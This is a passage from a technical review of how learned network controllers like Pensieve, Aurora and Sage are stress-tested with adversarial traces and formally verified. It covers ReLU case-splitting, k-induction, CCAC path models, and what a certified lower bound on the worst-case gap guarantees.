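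In CCLab, by contrast, random traces did little harm. Orca still used 95.6% of the capacity and TCP Illinois 98.7%, so the adversary's choices caused the losses that followed. The benefit of a search over random testing evidently depends on how harsh the permitted conditions are, and CCLab's were milder than REGUARD's.

In an earlier version of their paper, Hè and colleagues describe REGUARD's gaps as "orders of magnitude larger" than those from Genet, Indago and the 2019 adversary. That is true for Pensieve, but random traces produced gaps within a factor of seven of REGUARD's. In the current abstract, REGUARD's advantage over its strongest rivals ranges from 57% to sixfold, while in the results section it ranges from 1.6 to 7 times. The detailed results explain the difference, with an advantage of 57% for Sage, about sixfold for the load balancer Park and about sevenfold for Pensieve.

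According to the abstract, the three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. Sage lost 64%, and Park lost 43% by sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. Pensieve's loss is not given as a percentage because its scores have no lower limit.

### Small errors in Pensieve's inputs

Small measurement errors can also make Pensieve stall much more, even without extreme network conditions. *Robustifying Neural Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms Against Noisy and Adversarial Network Conditions* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, altered the measurements that Pensieve receives, such as throughput history and buffer level. Errors of at most 5% to 10% increased the time spent stalling by a factor of 5 to 10. Bayesian optimisation, which needs only Pensieve's outputs, found errors that caused up to 20% more stalling than those found by a method that uses the gradients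 of Pensieve's neural network.

The adversary in these tests chose the most harmful errors within the limit, so ordinary measurement noise would do less damage. It could also combine readings that no real connection would produce together. Even a tenfold increase may leave little stalling if the starting level is low. In the Puffer trial, for instance, Pensieve stalled for 0.17% of viewing time, and ten times that would be 1.7%, or about one second per minute.

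## What formal verification has proved about these controllers

A formal verifier can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas a search for traces on which a controller fails can't show that it has found them all. Since 2019, researchers have applied verifiers to Pensieve, Aurora and close variants of both, proving some properties, refuting others with counterexamples and running out of time on the rest. Each property describes what the controller decides when its measurements lie in certain ranges, for example that it eventually slows down if it keeps losing half of its packets. None of the studies proved a limit on the gap over a whole trace.

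### Turning a neural network into cases

The hidden units in most of these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, u, and outputs max(0, u). The unit is on if u is positive and off otherwise. For a given set of units that are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a verifier can use standard methods to find its smallest and largest values.

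To verify a property, the user specifies the input ranges to check and the outputs that the property forbids. A solver then searches those ranges for an input that produces a forbidden output. It returns either such an input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists.

Take a made-up congestion controller with a single measurement, x, the extra delay on the path as a fraction of the minimum RTT. It has two hidden units and one output:

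h₁ = max(0, x − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 0.6)

a = 0.3 + h₁ − h₂

The controller raises its rate if a is positive. To check that it does so whenever x is between 0 and 0.5, the solver searches for an x in that range with a ≤ 0.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges of values through the network. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so a lies between −0.1 and 0.6. This doesn't settle the question, because it treats the two units as independent. An output of −0.1 is impossible, since x would have to be at most 0.2 for the first unit and exactly 0.5 for the second. Splitting each unit into its two cases removes the problem.

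| First unit | Second unit | Possible when x is | Output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| On | Off | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 + x | 0.3 |
| On | On | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.7 − x | 0.2 |
| Off | On | never | none | none |

The output never falls below 0.2, so the property holds for every x in the range. If the user extends the range to 1, the third case allows outputs below zero and the solver might return x = 0.8, where a is −0.1. That refutes the wider property but doesn't reveal a fault in the controller, because slowing down is sensible when the RTT is 80% above its minimum. The user would have to correct the property rather than the controller.

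Solvers differ in how they split the problem. Marabou splits on the units, as in the table. Mixed-integer programming leaves the same choice to a general-purpose optimiser. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, by Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, uses this method. It writes each weighted sum as u = y − s, with y and s non-negative, and adds a variable that must be 0 or 1. Setting the variable to 1 forces s to zero, so the unit outputs u, and setting it to 0 forces y to zero, so the unit outputs 0. Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes ranges through the network and can split the input range wherever the result is inconclusive. In the example, splitting at 0.25 and 0.375 gives three ranges with outputs of at least 0.3, 0.2 and 0.075, which also proves the property.

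### How hard the problem is

Each unit can be on or off, so n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations. That is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the 48 hidden units in Aurora's network and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ for Pensieve's 384 units.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But no known method finds counterexamples, or proves there are none, in a reasonable time for every network. A method that did would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

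This result concerns the worst case over all ReLU networks and all properties, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and a solver may not have to check all 2ⁿ combinations. If x lies between 0 and 0.2 in the example, both units are always off and the solver has no cases to split. Narrow input ranges fix many units as on or off in the same way. A solver will also always reach an answer given enough time. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* that this is often untrue for ordinary hand-written programs.

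Learned network controllers are among the easier cases for formal verification because their neural networks can be small. Designers give them a few dozen meaningful numbers as input, such as recent delays and throughputs, whereas an image classifier has to extract its own features from raw pixels and usually needs a much larger neural network.

### Proofs about a single decision

Kazak and colleagues built Verily, which they believe was the first verifier for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. They tested two properties of the released version of Pensieve. The first requires Pensieve to pick the top bitrate for the last chunk if the buffer is well filled and each recent chunk arrived at the top bitrate in under 4 seconds. The second requires the lowest bitrate if the buffer holds less than 4 seconds and the recent chunks all arrived slowly even at the lowest bitrate.

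Verily refuted both properties. In 55 of its counterexamples to the first, Pensieve switched directly to the lowest bitrate. Under the QoE formula, this lowers the chunk's score by 8 points, about as much as a 1.9-second stall.

The search was incomplete because Marabou couldn't handle a product of two unknowns, and a chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time has to equal its size. Kazak and colleagues therefore fixed the download times, limited the throughputs to matching values and ran 160 such queries for each property, each taking about 40 seconds on a laptop. This was enough to refute the properties, because each refutation needed only one counterexample. If all 160 queries had found no counterexample, other download times could still have caused a violation.

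Verily's third test concerned Custard, a congestion controller from the same group as Aurora. Kazak and colleagues tested whether Custard, alone on a link, could get stuck at a rate below capacity. They looked for a history with constant rates, constant latency and no loss, after which Custard would keep its rate unchanged and so see the same history again. Verily proved in about a minute that no such history exists within the ranges they set. The proof covers only an exactly constant rate, so a controller that alternated between two low rates could pass while wasting just as much of the link.

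Dethise and colleagues used a verifier to prove that if Pensieve's last four throughput measurements were all 1,200 kbps, then 1,200 kbps is never its most probable choice of bitrate, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve still picks it occasionally because it chooses bitrates by random draw. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely requested 1,200 kbps, even when that bitrate looked ideal, but only on a limited set of traces. In their introduction, Dethise and colleagues claim that no input makes 1,200 kbps the most probable choice, but the proof they describe assumes those four measurements.

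The tested network had about 110,000 trainable weights, and most verification queries took seconds or a few minutes. Its last layer uses a nonlinear function to turn scores into probabilities, but this function preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier only had to find the largest score.

They also measured how much Pensieve's inputs would have to change before its preferred bitrate changed. They started from two points, one with steady throughput and an average buffer, and one from a test recording where Pensieve had given several bitrates a high probability. The figures are percentages of each input's full range.

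| Inputs that may change | Change needed, steady case | Change needed, uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| All throughput measurements | 28.8% | 8.5% |
| Buffer level | 33.5% | 14.0% |

Any smaller change provably leaves the decision the same, to within the 0.1% steps of the search. But each figure holds only around one starting point. A video session passes through many others, and at some of them a smaller change would probably alter the decision.

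A related test let one group of inputs take any value. The sizes of the next chunk at the six bitrates never affected the decision at either starting point. Pensieve would have made the same choice even if its input had listed the 750 kbps version as being as large as the 4,300 kbps one. When all the download times could vary in the steady case, the solver reached its one-hour limit without an answer, but it took only about seven seconds to prove that varying just the four most recent ones made no difference.

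### Following several decisions

A controller may correct a poor choice at the next step. To find out whether it does, a verifier has to follow a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next observation. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, by Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), introduced whiRL, a tool that does this by bounded model checking.

whiRL makes k copies of the network, one for each decision, and joins them with rules for which state may follow which. Aurora's state consists of 30 numbers, three statistics for each of the last ten intervals. The next state must contain nine of those intervals, shifted by one place, and one new interval. The solver treats the k copies as a single network with k times as many units. The number of on-off combinations therefore rises from 2ⁿ to 2ᵏⁿ.

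Suppose the made-up controller starts with an empty queue. If it raises its rate, the extra delay x grows by at most 0.2 before the next decision; otherwise, x falls by 0.1 to 0.2. The question is whether x can ever reach 0.95. In a run of five states, x can be at most 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so there is no violation. The sixth state remains unchecked. Adding more copies covers longer runs, but still only up to a fixed length.

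Induction can remove the limit. The solver now checks any state with x below 0.95, however the controller got there. The controller raises its rate only if x is below 0.7, so the next value is below 0.9. If it doesn't raise its rate, x falls. No step can take x from below 0.95 to 0.95 or above, so x stays below 0.95 forever if it starts there. A condition that holds at the start and that no step can break is called an invariant. Sometimes a single step isn't enough to prove the condition, and k-induction then uses k consecutive states.

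A similar query can prove that something desirable keeps happening. To show that the controller never permanently stops raising its rate, the solver looks for k consecutive states, starting from any state, in which the controller doesn't raise the rate. There can be four such states in a row, with x at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but not five, because x will have fallen to 0.6 or less by the fifth. The controller therefore raises its rate at least once in every five decisions, however long it runs.

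That conclusion depends on the rule that the delay falls whenever the controller doesn't speed up. If other traffic could keep the queue full, the controller might never speed up again. Eliyahu and colleagues handle this uncertainty by using rules that allow every step that could really happen and some that couldn't. A proof then still covers all real runs, but a counterexample may contain an impossible step.

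### What whiRL and whiRL 2.0 found

Marabou doesn't support the smooth activation function in Aurora's original network, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLU units and got similar rewards. They also made Pensieve always take its most probable bitrate instead of sampling one. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) then introduced whiRL 2.0, which added k-induction and a search for invariants.

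For Aurora, "good conditions" means that latency has stayed within 1% of its minimum for all ten intervals in the controller's history and every packet has arrived. "Heavy loss" means that latency is equally low but at least half of the packets are lost, as can happen on a link with a very small buffer.

| Property | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, good conditions: does not leave its rate unchanged for ever | No violation up to k = 10 | Not reported |
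| Aurora, good conditions: eventually raises its rate | Violated at k = 2 | Proved for any length with k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora, heavy loss: lowers its rate at once | Violated at k = 1 | Not proved |
| Aurora, heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | No violation up to k = 8, then timed out | Proved for any length with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, fast downloads: does not fetch a whole short video at the lowest bitrate | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | Not proved |
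| Pensieve, slow downloads and a nearly empty buffer: does not keep choosing higher bitrates | No violation from k = 2 to k = 8 | Proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes |

The clearest success is the proof that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss. whiRL's queries on this property took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8, and they hit the 24-hour limit at k = 9. The proof by k-induction needed only five copies of the network and covers runs of any length. It also implies that under these conditions Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. It doesn't limit the size of the reductions, so the rate could still keep growing if every four increases were followed by one small cut.

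The first property in the table is weaker than it sounds, because it only forbids an output of exactly zero in every interval. Aurora would satisfy it even by slowing down continuously. In whiRL's counterexample to the second property, Aurora did this in good conditions, lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and then staying there.

whiRL 2.0's result contradicts that counterexample. Amir and colleagues report a proof that Aurora always eventually raises its rate in good conditions, and say that they used the earlier formulation of the property. Both results can't be right for the same network and the same rules. A repeating pair of states in which Aurora never speeds up would supply a violation of any length, so k-induction would have failed. The two tools may have tested differently trained networks, or one of them may have encoded the property wrongly. Until someone reruns both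 queries on one published network, it is safest to treat the question of whether Aurora can get stuck at its minimum rate as open.

The Pensieve results fit its reward, which penalises stalls heavily. whiRL found videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which Pensieve requested the lowest bitrate throughout, even though every chunk after the first arrived quickly. Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve behaves cautiously on slow connections, as the property requires, assuming each chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to arrive. A chunk at the lowest bitrate takes 15 seconds on a 0.08 Mbps link, so the proof doesn't apply to the nearly dead links on which REGUARD found its largest gaps. It also doesn't cover the original Pensieve's random draws.

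The proof also covers only one set of weights. Two years earlier, Verily had refuted a very similar property on the released Pensieve network, although with slightly different limits on the buffer and download times.

Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, all with similar average rewards, and used a binary search to find how heavy losses had to be before each copy was certain to slow down. At each step, the solver either proved that the copy always slowed down within a given range of losses or found an exception, and the search narrowed the range accordingly. The threshold depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent losses for some copies, and on the absolute level of those losses for others. Verification revealed this difference within seconds, showing that controllers with similar average rewards but different weights can react differently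 to conditions outside their training data.

The same kind of search can bound the damage when a property fails. Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate in good network conditions, and whiRL 2.0 can find the largest such cut in one interval. For example, if whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora's output never falls to −4, Aurora's update rule would limit the cut to about 9%.

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran whiRL at intervals during training. Aurora satisfied the first and fourth properties in the table after one training episode, but still didn't satisfy the second or third after seven. More training of the same kind evidently would not help, and they suggest adding hand-written rules to override the network in such cases.

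### Comparing two nearby inputs

The whiRL properties cover narrow, extreme conditions, because those are the conditions in which an expert can say what the right decision is. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) avoid having to name the right decision. Their tool, diffRL, runs two copies of the controller on slightly different inputs and compares the results. A property has the form

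f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in the input range and every permitted change s,

where π(x) is the controller's decision, f measures how much the decision changed in an undesirable direction and d is the tolerance. For instance, if the measured throughput rises and everything else stays the same, Pensieve shouldn't choose a much lower bitrate. The solver considers every x in the range at once, so nobody has to pick individual states to check.

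Pensieve picks the highest-scoring bitrate, a step that is awkward for solvers, so diffRL splits each property into separate queries, one for each forbidden pair of bitrates. Zangooei and colleagues counted it as a violation if the bitrate fell three or more levels, such as from 1,850 to 300 kbps, even though throughput had risen. Six pairs fit that description, and the property holds if none of these drops can occur. The property allows drops of one or two levels.

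Each query allowed inputs to change by at most 0.01 and had a time limit of 600 seconds. Queries also differed in how much of each input's range the solver had to cover. At 60%, for example, the lowest and highest fifth were left out. Gurobi, which uses mixed-integer programming, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN together settled most Pensieve queries at 60% and 80%. At 100%, many more remained unresolved, particularly for the property that small input errors shouldn't change the bitrate much.

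Neither solver was enough alone. For a Pensieve network with 103,174 weights, about 60% of the settled queries got an answer from one solver while the other timed out. With 27,142 weights, that share fell to about 35% and the number of unresolved queries fell by about 45%. The smaller network earned nearly the same reward, so in this case a design that was easier to verify cost almost nothing. (Marabou couldn't process either network, because they handle each group of inputs separately.)

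Some violations of the throughput property remained at the end of training, and some queries that the solvers had proved safe at one stage became unsafe later. A new version of a controller therefore needs new proofs. These can take more or less time than the old ones, because the share of unresolved queries varied considerably between training stages of the same network.

Zangooei and colleagues used a version of Aurora that remembers three intervals and so has nine inputs. They looked for small changes that would turn a clear increase in the rate into a clear decrease.

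| Property | Middle 70% of each input's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| More packets acknowledged: does not switch from speeding up to slowing down | Proved by all three solvers | Violated |
| Lower latency: does not switch from speeding up to slowing down | Proved by all three solvers | Violated |
| Small errors in any input: do not reverse the direction | Proved by all three solvers | Violated |

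Gurobi found all three violations on the full range, while Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out. If Zangooei and colleagues had used only Marabou or only Alpha-Beta-CROWN, they would have had proofs for the middle of the range but missed the violations outside it.

The proofs cover the middle 70% of each input's range, which with nine inputs is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all combinations. They exclude the extremes, which include some ordinary conditions. On an uncongested link, for example, latency is at its minimum and every packet gets through, so both measurements are at an end of their natural range.

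The violations may also be minor. The threshold for a clear increase or decrease was an average output of 0.25 in either direction. Under Aurora's original update rule, an output of that size changes the rate by about 0.6% in one interval, so a single such reversal would hardly affect a download. The solver checked only one decision, so the result doesn't show whether reversals would recur and add up.

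## Why proofs stop short of whole-session performance

A proof that a controller never falls far behind its reference would have to show, for some number G, that

J(π′; e) − J(π; e) ≤ G

for every trace *e* in the feasible set and every reference policy π′. J adds up the score of a whole session. The verifier therefore needs the controller's neural network, a packet-level model of the connection, the reference's own run on the same trace, and a way to sum scores over hundreds or thousands of steps. whiRL and diffRL, which produced many of the proofs about Pensieve and Aurora, work with the neural network and at most a rough description of what it may observe next. Neither includes a reference's run or a session score.

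### Long sessions

whiRL follows several decisions by joining copies of the controller's network. Its Pensieve queries took a few seconds for two chunks and about an hour for eight, as Eliyahu and colleagues report, so each extra chunk roughly tripled the time. At that rate, a 48-chunk session would take about 10¹⁵ years. The extrapolation is crude, because solving times vary widely between queries, but the joined network would have 48 × 384 = 18,432 hidden units. Sage decides every 10 milliseconds, so the 50-second trace on which it recovered slowly from a drop in capacity contains 5,000 decisions.

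Induction avoids long chains of steps when each step preserves the property, as with an upper limit on delay. A total score changes at every step, so the proof has to limit how fast the lost points accumulate. The simplest method is to bound the points lost in one step and multiply by the number of steps. Under Sage's scoring formula, a nearly idle sender scores 0.60 points less per step than one that fills the link without queueing or dropping packets. Over 5,000 steps, the bound is 3,000 points, which is what Sage would lose if it never sent anything.

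Suppose that capacity drops at most once every ten seconds and that Sage always recovers within two. It then loses at most 600 points. To prove this, the verifier needs a function V of the state of the controller and the network, such that at every step

loss + V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ g.

Adding these inequalities over T steps cancels the intermediate values of V and limits the total loss to at most gT + V(first state) − V(last state). V rises a little on good steps and falls to offset the larger losses after a drop. In this example g is 0.12, and V has to depend on both Sage's state and the time since the last drop. None of the studies of learned controllers described here found such a function.

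Pensieve's random choice of bitrate also complicates proofs. The gap uses the average score over all the bitrates Pensieve might draw, but whiRL and diffRL handle only a version that always picks the most probable one. Eliyahu and colleagues leave random policies to future work.

### Code without a model

According to Hè and colleagues, an exact model of Sage's throughput would have to include the neural network, how the Linux kernel spaces out packets, the timing of acknowledgements, the queue and the changing link, over hundreds of round trips. Leaving something out can hide a failure. The worst BBR result in AdvNet came from a bug in the kernel's handling of late packets, so a proof about BBR's published algorithm would have missed it.

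Formal work on congestion control usually simplifies the network too. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) notes that earlier studies make strong assumptions, for example that the path never duplicates packets and never reorders or loses acknowledgements. Its authors believe they are the first to formally verify properties of the standard rule for the retransmission timeout. The paper also describes a new implementation of that rule that passed all fourteen tests run by the developers of the testing tool PacketDrill, although someone else later used the same tool to find a bug in the implementation.

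*CC-Fuzz* (2022) argues that formal methods become intractable as a model gets closer to real code or covers a longer period. Its example is BBR's search for the minimum RTT, which normally happens about every ten seconds, or every 250 round trips on a 40-millisecond path. Its two authors had built a search tool, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of proof, but both later co-wrote *Towards provably performant congestion control* with Agarwal, Arun and colleagues. That paper approaches the problem through design, setting out which actions any well-performing controller must take and how much information is provably enough for choosing a sending rate.

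### States that cannot occur

A verifier of whole sessions, like whiRL, would probably need loose rules that also allow some steps no real network could take. Such rules can produce impossible counterexamples and make the proven limit G far too high.

If a verifier lets each of Sage's 69 inputs vary freely, it will consider impossible states, such as one in which the minimum RTT exceeds the maximum. Of the 69 inputs, 54 are the averages, minima and maxima of six kinds of measurement over three windows, which makes 18 sets of three values. When the three values differ, only one of their six possible orders is valid, with the minimum lowest and the maximum highest. If the values in each set are drawn independently from a common range, about one combination in 10¹⁴ has all 18 sets in the valid order.

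Solvers can easily enforce these orders, because each is a simple inequality. Relationships that multiply two unknowns are harder to express. For example, the number of packets in flight on a steady connection equals the delivery rate times the RTT, so 2,000 packets a second and an RTT of 50 milliseconds give 100 packets in flight. The rate and the RTT may both be unknown. Kazak and colleagues avoided this kind of product in Pensieve by fixing the download times.

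The summaries also omit information that determines their next values. Suppose a window holds three RTT measurements and the next one is 55 milliseconds.

| Measurements, oldest first | Minimum, average, maximum | Minimum after the next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 ms | 40, 50, 60 ms | 50 ms |
| 60, 50, 40 ms | 40, 50, 60 ms | 40 ms |

Sage receives the same three numbers in both cases, but the next minimum differs because a different measurement leaves the window. An exact model therefore has to store every measurement. A looser model has to allow both outcomes, and over thousands of steps it can combine these outcomes into histories that no connection could produce.

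Zangooei and colleagues point out that a user who gets an unrealistic counterexample can narrow the input ranges and try again. This is practical when each counterexample is a single decision. In a run of 5,000 decisions, it would be much harder to find the impossible step and write a rule that excludes it without also excluding real behaviour.

### Comparing two runs

diffRL compares two copies of one controller on a single decision. For the gap, a verifier has to compare complete runs of different programs. Sage and BBR may face the same link, but after a few packets they have different windows, queues and timers. The verifier has to model both runs in full, which roughly doubles the problem if the two programs are equally complex.

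Sage's gap to the best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno is at most G exactly when its gap to each of them is at most G. Bounding the gap to the best therefore takes only three separate proofs, each with two runs.

The verifier can also include a planner that knows the future, and it doesn't have to find the best bitrates for each trace separately. The solver searches for a violation by choosing the trace and the planner's bitrates together. Any combination that beats Pensieve by more than G refutes the claim. If no combination does, the claim holds for the best possible planner.

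Alternatively, the verifier can replace the reference's run with an upper limit on its score. No sender can deliver more than the link's capacity, so if a controller always uses at least half of that capacity, its throughput can trail any other controller's by at most half the capacity. But this bound may be much larger than the true gap on links that no sender could fill.

### CCAC and the adversarial path

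*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) proved limits of this kind for hand-written controllers. With its tool, CCAC, the user writes the controller as logical formulas and asks, for instance, whether the window can fall below 90% of the bandwidth-delay product within 8 round trips. The solver Z3 then either finds behaviour allowed by the path model that causes the bad outcome or proves that none exists.

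The model path has one queue of packets and another of tokens, each of which permits it to send one byte. Tokens arrive at the link rate C. The path may hold packets back even when it has tokens, but it must use every token it keeps within D seconds. It may discard tokens only when it has more of them than bytes waiting to be sent. If S(t) is the amount sent by time *t* and W(t) the amount of tokens discarded, these rules imply

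C(t − D) − W(t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ Ct − W(t).

If a 12 Mbps link has D set to 40 milliseconds and a queue that never empties, the path discards no tokens, and between 960 and 1,000 packets leave in the first second. The path can pause for 40 milliseconds and then release 40 packets at once, much as Wi-Fi does when it groups packets. The model assigns no probabilities to such behaviour, so CCAC analyses only worst cases.

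The rule on discarding tokens prevents the path from sitting idle while packets wait, since no controller could perform well if that happened. Arun and colleagues say their first models were too permissive and included conditions no controller could handle. They therefore exclude such networks by restricting the path, whereas REGUARD accounts for them by subtracting a reference's score.

CCAC's clearest performance result is for Copa, a hand-written controller that responds to delay. With one source of irregular delay on the path, Copa's utilisation can fall to 50% but no lower. With several such sources in a row, CCAC found behaviour that brought utilisation close to zero. The first result means that no rival can exceed Copa's throughput by more than half the link's capacity on any path the model allows.

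CCAC also found an unexpected failure in the classic scheme that enlarges the window steadily and halves it after a loss. After some losses halve the window, the sender detects more losses from the same window of data, which don't halve it again. Lost packets no longer count as in flight, so the sender releases a burst of new ones, which causes another loss. Utilisation can drop to 50% even when the buffer holds twice the bandwidth-delay product. For BBR, CCAC found path behaviour that keeps its probes from detecting spare bandwidth. Arun and colleagues devised a fix by hand, and CCAC could then no longer force low utilisation. Facebook had independently adopted the same fix in its own version of BBR.

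These results cover only short periods. Arun and colleagues' example questions cover 8 and 20 round trips, or about 0.3 and 0.8 seconds on a 40-millisecond path. CCAC's automatic proofs also assume that the link rate and propagation delay stay constant. To cover longer runs or changing capacity, the user has to find short statements that CCAC can prove and join them by induction. Sage's 50-second trace would last 1,250 round trips on a 40-millisecond path, and its capacity repeatedly changes between 150 and 5 Mbps.

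The model covers a single connection and rules out packet reordering, so it couldn't have produced the late packets behind the BBR failure that AdvNet found. The user must also be able to write the controller as manageable formulas. Arun and colleagues did this for three hand-written algorithms but not for any neural network.

Some of the looseness in CCAC's bounds comes from how it handles RTTs. Computing an RTT exactly would require finding where two lines cross, which means dividing one unknown by another. CCAC avoids the division by allowing a range of RTTs that includes the true one, and *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (2023) reports that this makes the bounds looser than necessary. That paper's tool, Virelay, lets the solver directly choose the times *t* and *t′* of the two events that define an RTT, so the RTT is *t* − *t′*. A proof about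 Sage's score would still need division, because one term in the score is the base RTT divided by the current RTT.

### Canopy's certificates

Canopy includes a neural network, but its proofs cover one decision at a time. Yang and colleagues define a property by a set X of recent histories and a set Y of acceptable actions. A certificate proves that the controller chooses an action in Y for every history in X. For example, X might contain histories with a long queueing delay, and Y the actions that don't enlarge the window.

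The verifier computes certificates by passing ranges through the neural network, storing each range as a centre and a deviation. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix *M*, the verifier multiplies the centres by *M* and the deviations by the absolute values in *M*. Suppose a unit computes *x* − 2*y*, with *x* at 0.5 ± 0.1 and *y* at 0.1 ± 0.05. The new centre is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the new deviation is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

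This is fast enough for Canopy to repeat at every training step. The computed range can be too wide, so failing to get a certificate doesn't prove that the controller misbehaves.

Canopy's main contribution is to use the computed range as a training signal. If acceptable outputs are at most 0, a controller whose range ends at 0.1 is much closer to a certificate than one whose range ends at 0.9. An ordinary verifier reports failure for both, but Canopy rewards the first more by adding a term to Orca's usual reward based on the distance between the computed and acceptable ranges. The version published at the EuroSys conference in 2026, *Canopy*, also uses the same certificates to evaluate trained models.

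The certificates leave out everything that happens after the decision. Cubic continues to adjust the window until the neural network acts again, and the queue depends on the link. A property may also cover only some inputs. If it concerns queueing delay, the verifier varies the delay and fixes the other inputs, so a certificate computed with a measured throughput of 20 Mbps doesn't apply at 10 Mbps.

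Yang and colleagues therefore had to measure performance in ordinary tests. A version of Canopy trained for good performance had 95th-percentile queueing delay up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar utilisation. But Chen and colleagues later found that Canopy had the longest queues on CCLab's adversarial traces. The two studies used different traces and may have used versions of Canopy trained for different properties. Even so, a controller with certificates for single decisions can still perform poorly over a whole run.

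### MetaOpt and problems without feedback

In 2024, Pooria Namyar, Behnaz Arzani and colleagues presented MetaOpt, which analyses heuristics (simple rules that give good but not always optimal answers). It uses a solver to look for the input on which a heuristic falls furthest behind the optimum. It applies only to heuristics that a user can write as optimisation problems.

For example, say each box holds 10 units, and items of size 4, 4, 6 and 6 arrive in that order. A rule that puts each item in the first box with room puts both 4s in one box and each 6 in its own, so it uses three boxes. The best packing pairs each 4 with a 6 and uses only two. A solver can treat the item sizes as unknowns and choose them to make the gap between the rule and the best packing as large as possible. If the solver runs to completion, it also proves that no other input in the model gives a larger gap.

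The items in this example don't depend on how the rule packed the earlier ones. Hè and colleagues say MetaOpt analyzes static inputs, while their own method searches over conditions that change as a controller runs. A result for a static input covers a single problem rather than a session, so it omits the feedback from a sender's last burst to its next delay measurement.

Short streaming sessions might still suit this approach. The simulator's rules for the buffer and stalls are simple arithmetic, and Dethise and colleagues have already written a version of Pensieve's network in a form such solvers accept. The solver would also have to choose the planner's bitrates. Bandwidths would probably have to come from a fixed list, because throughput is chunk size divided by download time. Solving time would again depend on the number of chunks.

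### How far the impracticality claim holds

Hè and colleagues write in their abstract that the "sequential and closed-loop nature" of learned controllers makes formal verification impractical. They argue for this but don't test it. They don't compare REGUARD with a verifier, so their results don't show how many steps a verifier could handle or how close its upper bound on the gap would be to the gaps REGUARD found.

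Their argument is convincing for Sage. A proof would have to combine a neural network with kernel code over thousands of decisions, and do the same for BBR. The questions Arun and colleagues describe span tens of round trips, for controllers that can be written as a few formulas and a path model that omits much of what the kernel does. Faster solvers alone wouldn't close this gap, because they would also need an accurate model of the code, which nobody has supplied.

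The argument is weaker for Pensieve and for Park, the load balancer, because REGUARD tests both in simulators, which are already explicit models of the system. A proof about Pensieve in its simulator would have to account for the session's length and the random choice of bitrates, but not for an unknown kernel.

Even a proof for five chunks would be useful, because REGUARD's planner looks only a few chunks ahead. Suppose a verifier proved that Pensieve never scores more than G points below the planner over five chunks, whatever state they start from. Ten five-chunk windows cover a 48-chunk session, so if the planner starts each window from Pensieve's current state, the total gap is at most 10G. G would be enormous on links as slow as 0.001 Mbps, but with a minimum of 0.2 Mbps it might be small enough to interest an operator. None of the studies described here reports trying this.

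The closed loop alone doesn't prevent proofs. CCAC models the loop between window and acknowledgements, and whiRL 2.0's proof that Aurora eventually slows down under heavy loss covers runs of any length. Both kinds of result are useful to an engineer, though neither gives the gap for a real session. The evidence supports the claim in the body of Hè and colleagues' paper, which is narrower than the one in the abstract. They accept that verification can certify properties when an explicit model is available, but call it intractable for Sage's throughput in emulation or production.

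## What a certified lower bound guarantees

Hè and colleagues write that REGUARD certifies a lower bound on a controller's worst-case gap. If a controller trails its reference by 0.55 on one trace in the feasible set, its worst-case gap is at least 0.55, however the tester found the trace. Their Theorem 1 also concerns how much larger the worst case could be, but that part depends on two errors that nobody has measured.

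### Deriving the bound

The proof distinguishes the true gap on a trace from the measured gap. The true gap R(e) compares the controller with the best policy in the reference class Π. The measured gap R̂(e) compares it with the reference that REGUARD actually runs, which may not be the best. Let ẽ be the trace that the search returns and e* the trace with the largest true gap in the feasible set. Then

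R̂(ẽ) ≤ R(ẽ) ≤ R(e*).

The measured gap on ẽ is at most the true gap on ẽ, because the reference policy is in Π and can't score higher than the best policy in Π. The true gap on ẽ is at most the true gap on e*, because e* has the largest true gap of any trace in the set. The measured gap on ẽ is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case gap.

An upper limit requires two more quantities. The search error ε is how far the measured gap on ẽ falls short of the largest measured gap on any trace in the feasible set. The reference error δ(e) is how far the reference used on trace *e* falls short of the best policy in Π. With these,

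R(e*) ≤ R̂(e*) + δ(e*) ≤ R̂(ẽ) + ε + δ(e*).

On the worst trace, the true gap is at most δ(e*) larger than the measured gap. The measured gap on the worst trace is at most ε larger than the measured gap on the found trace.

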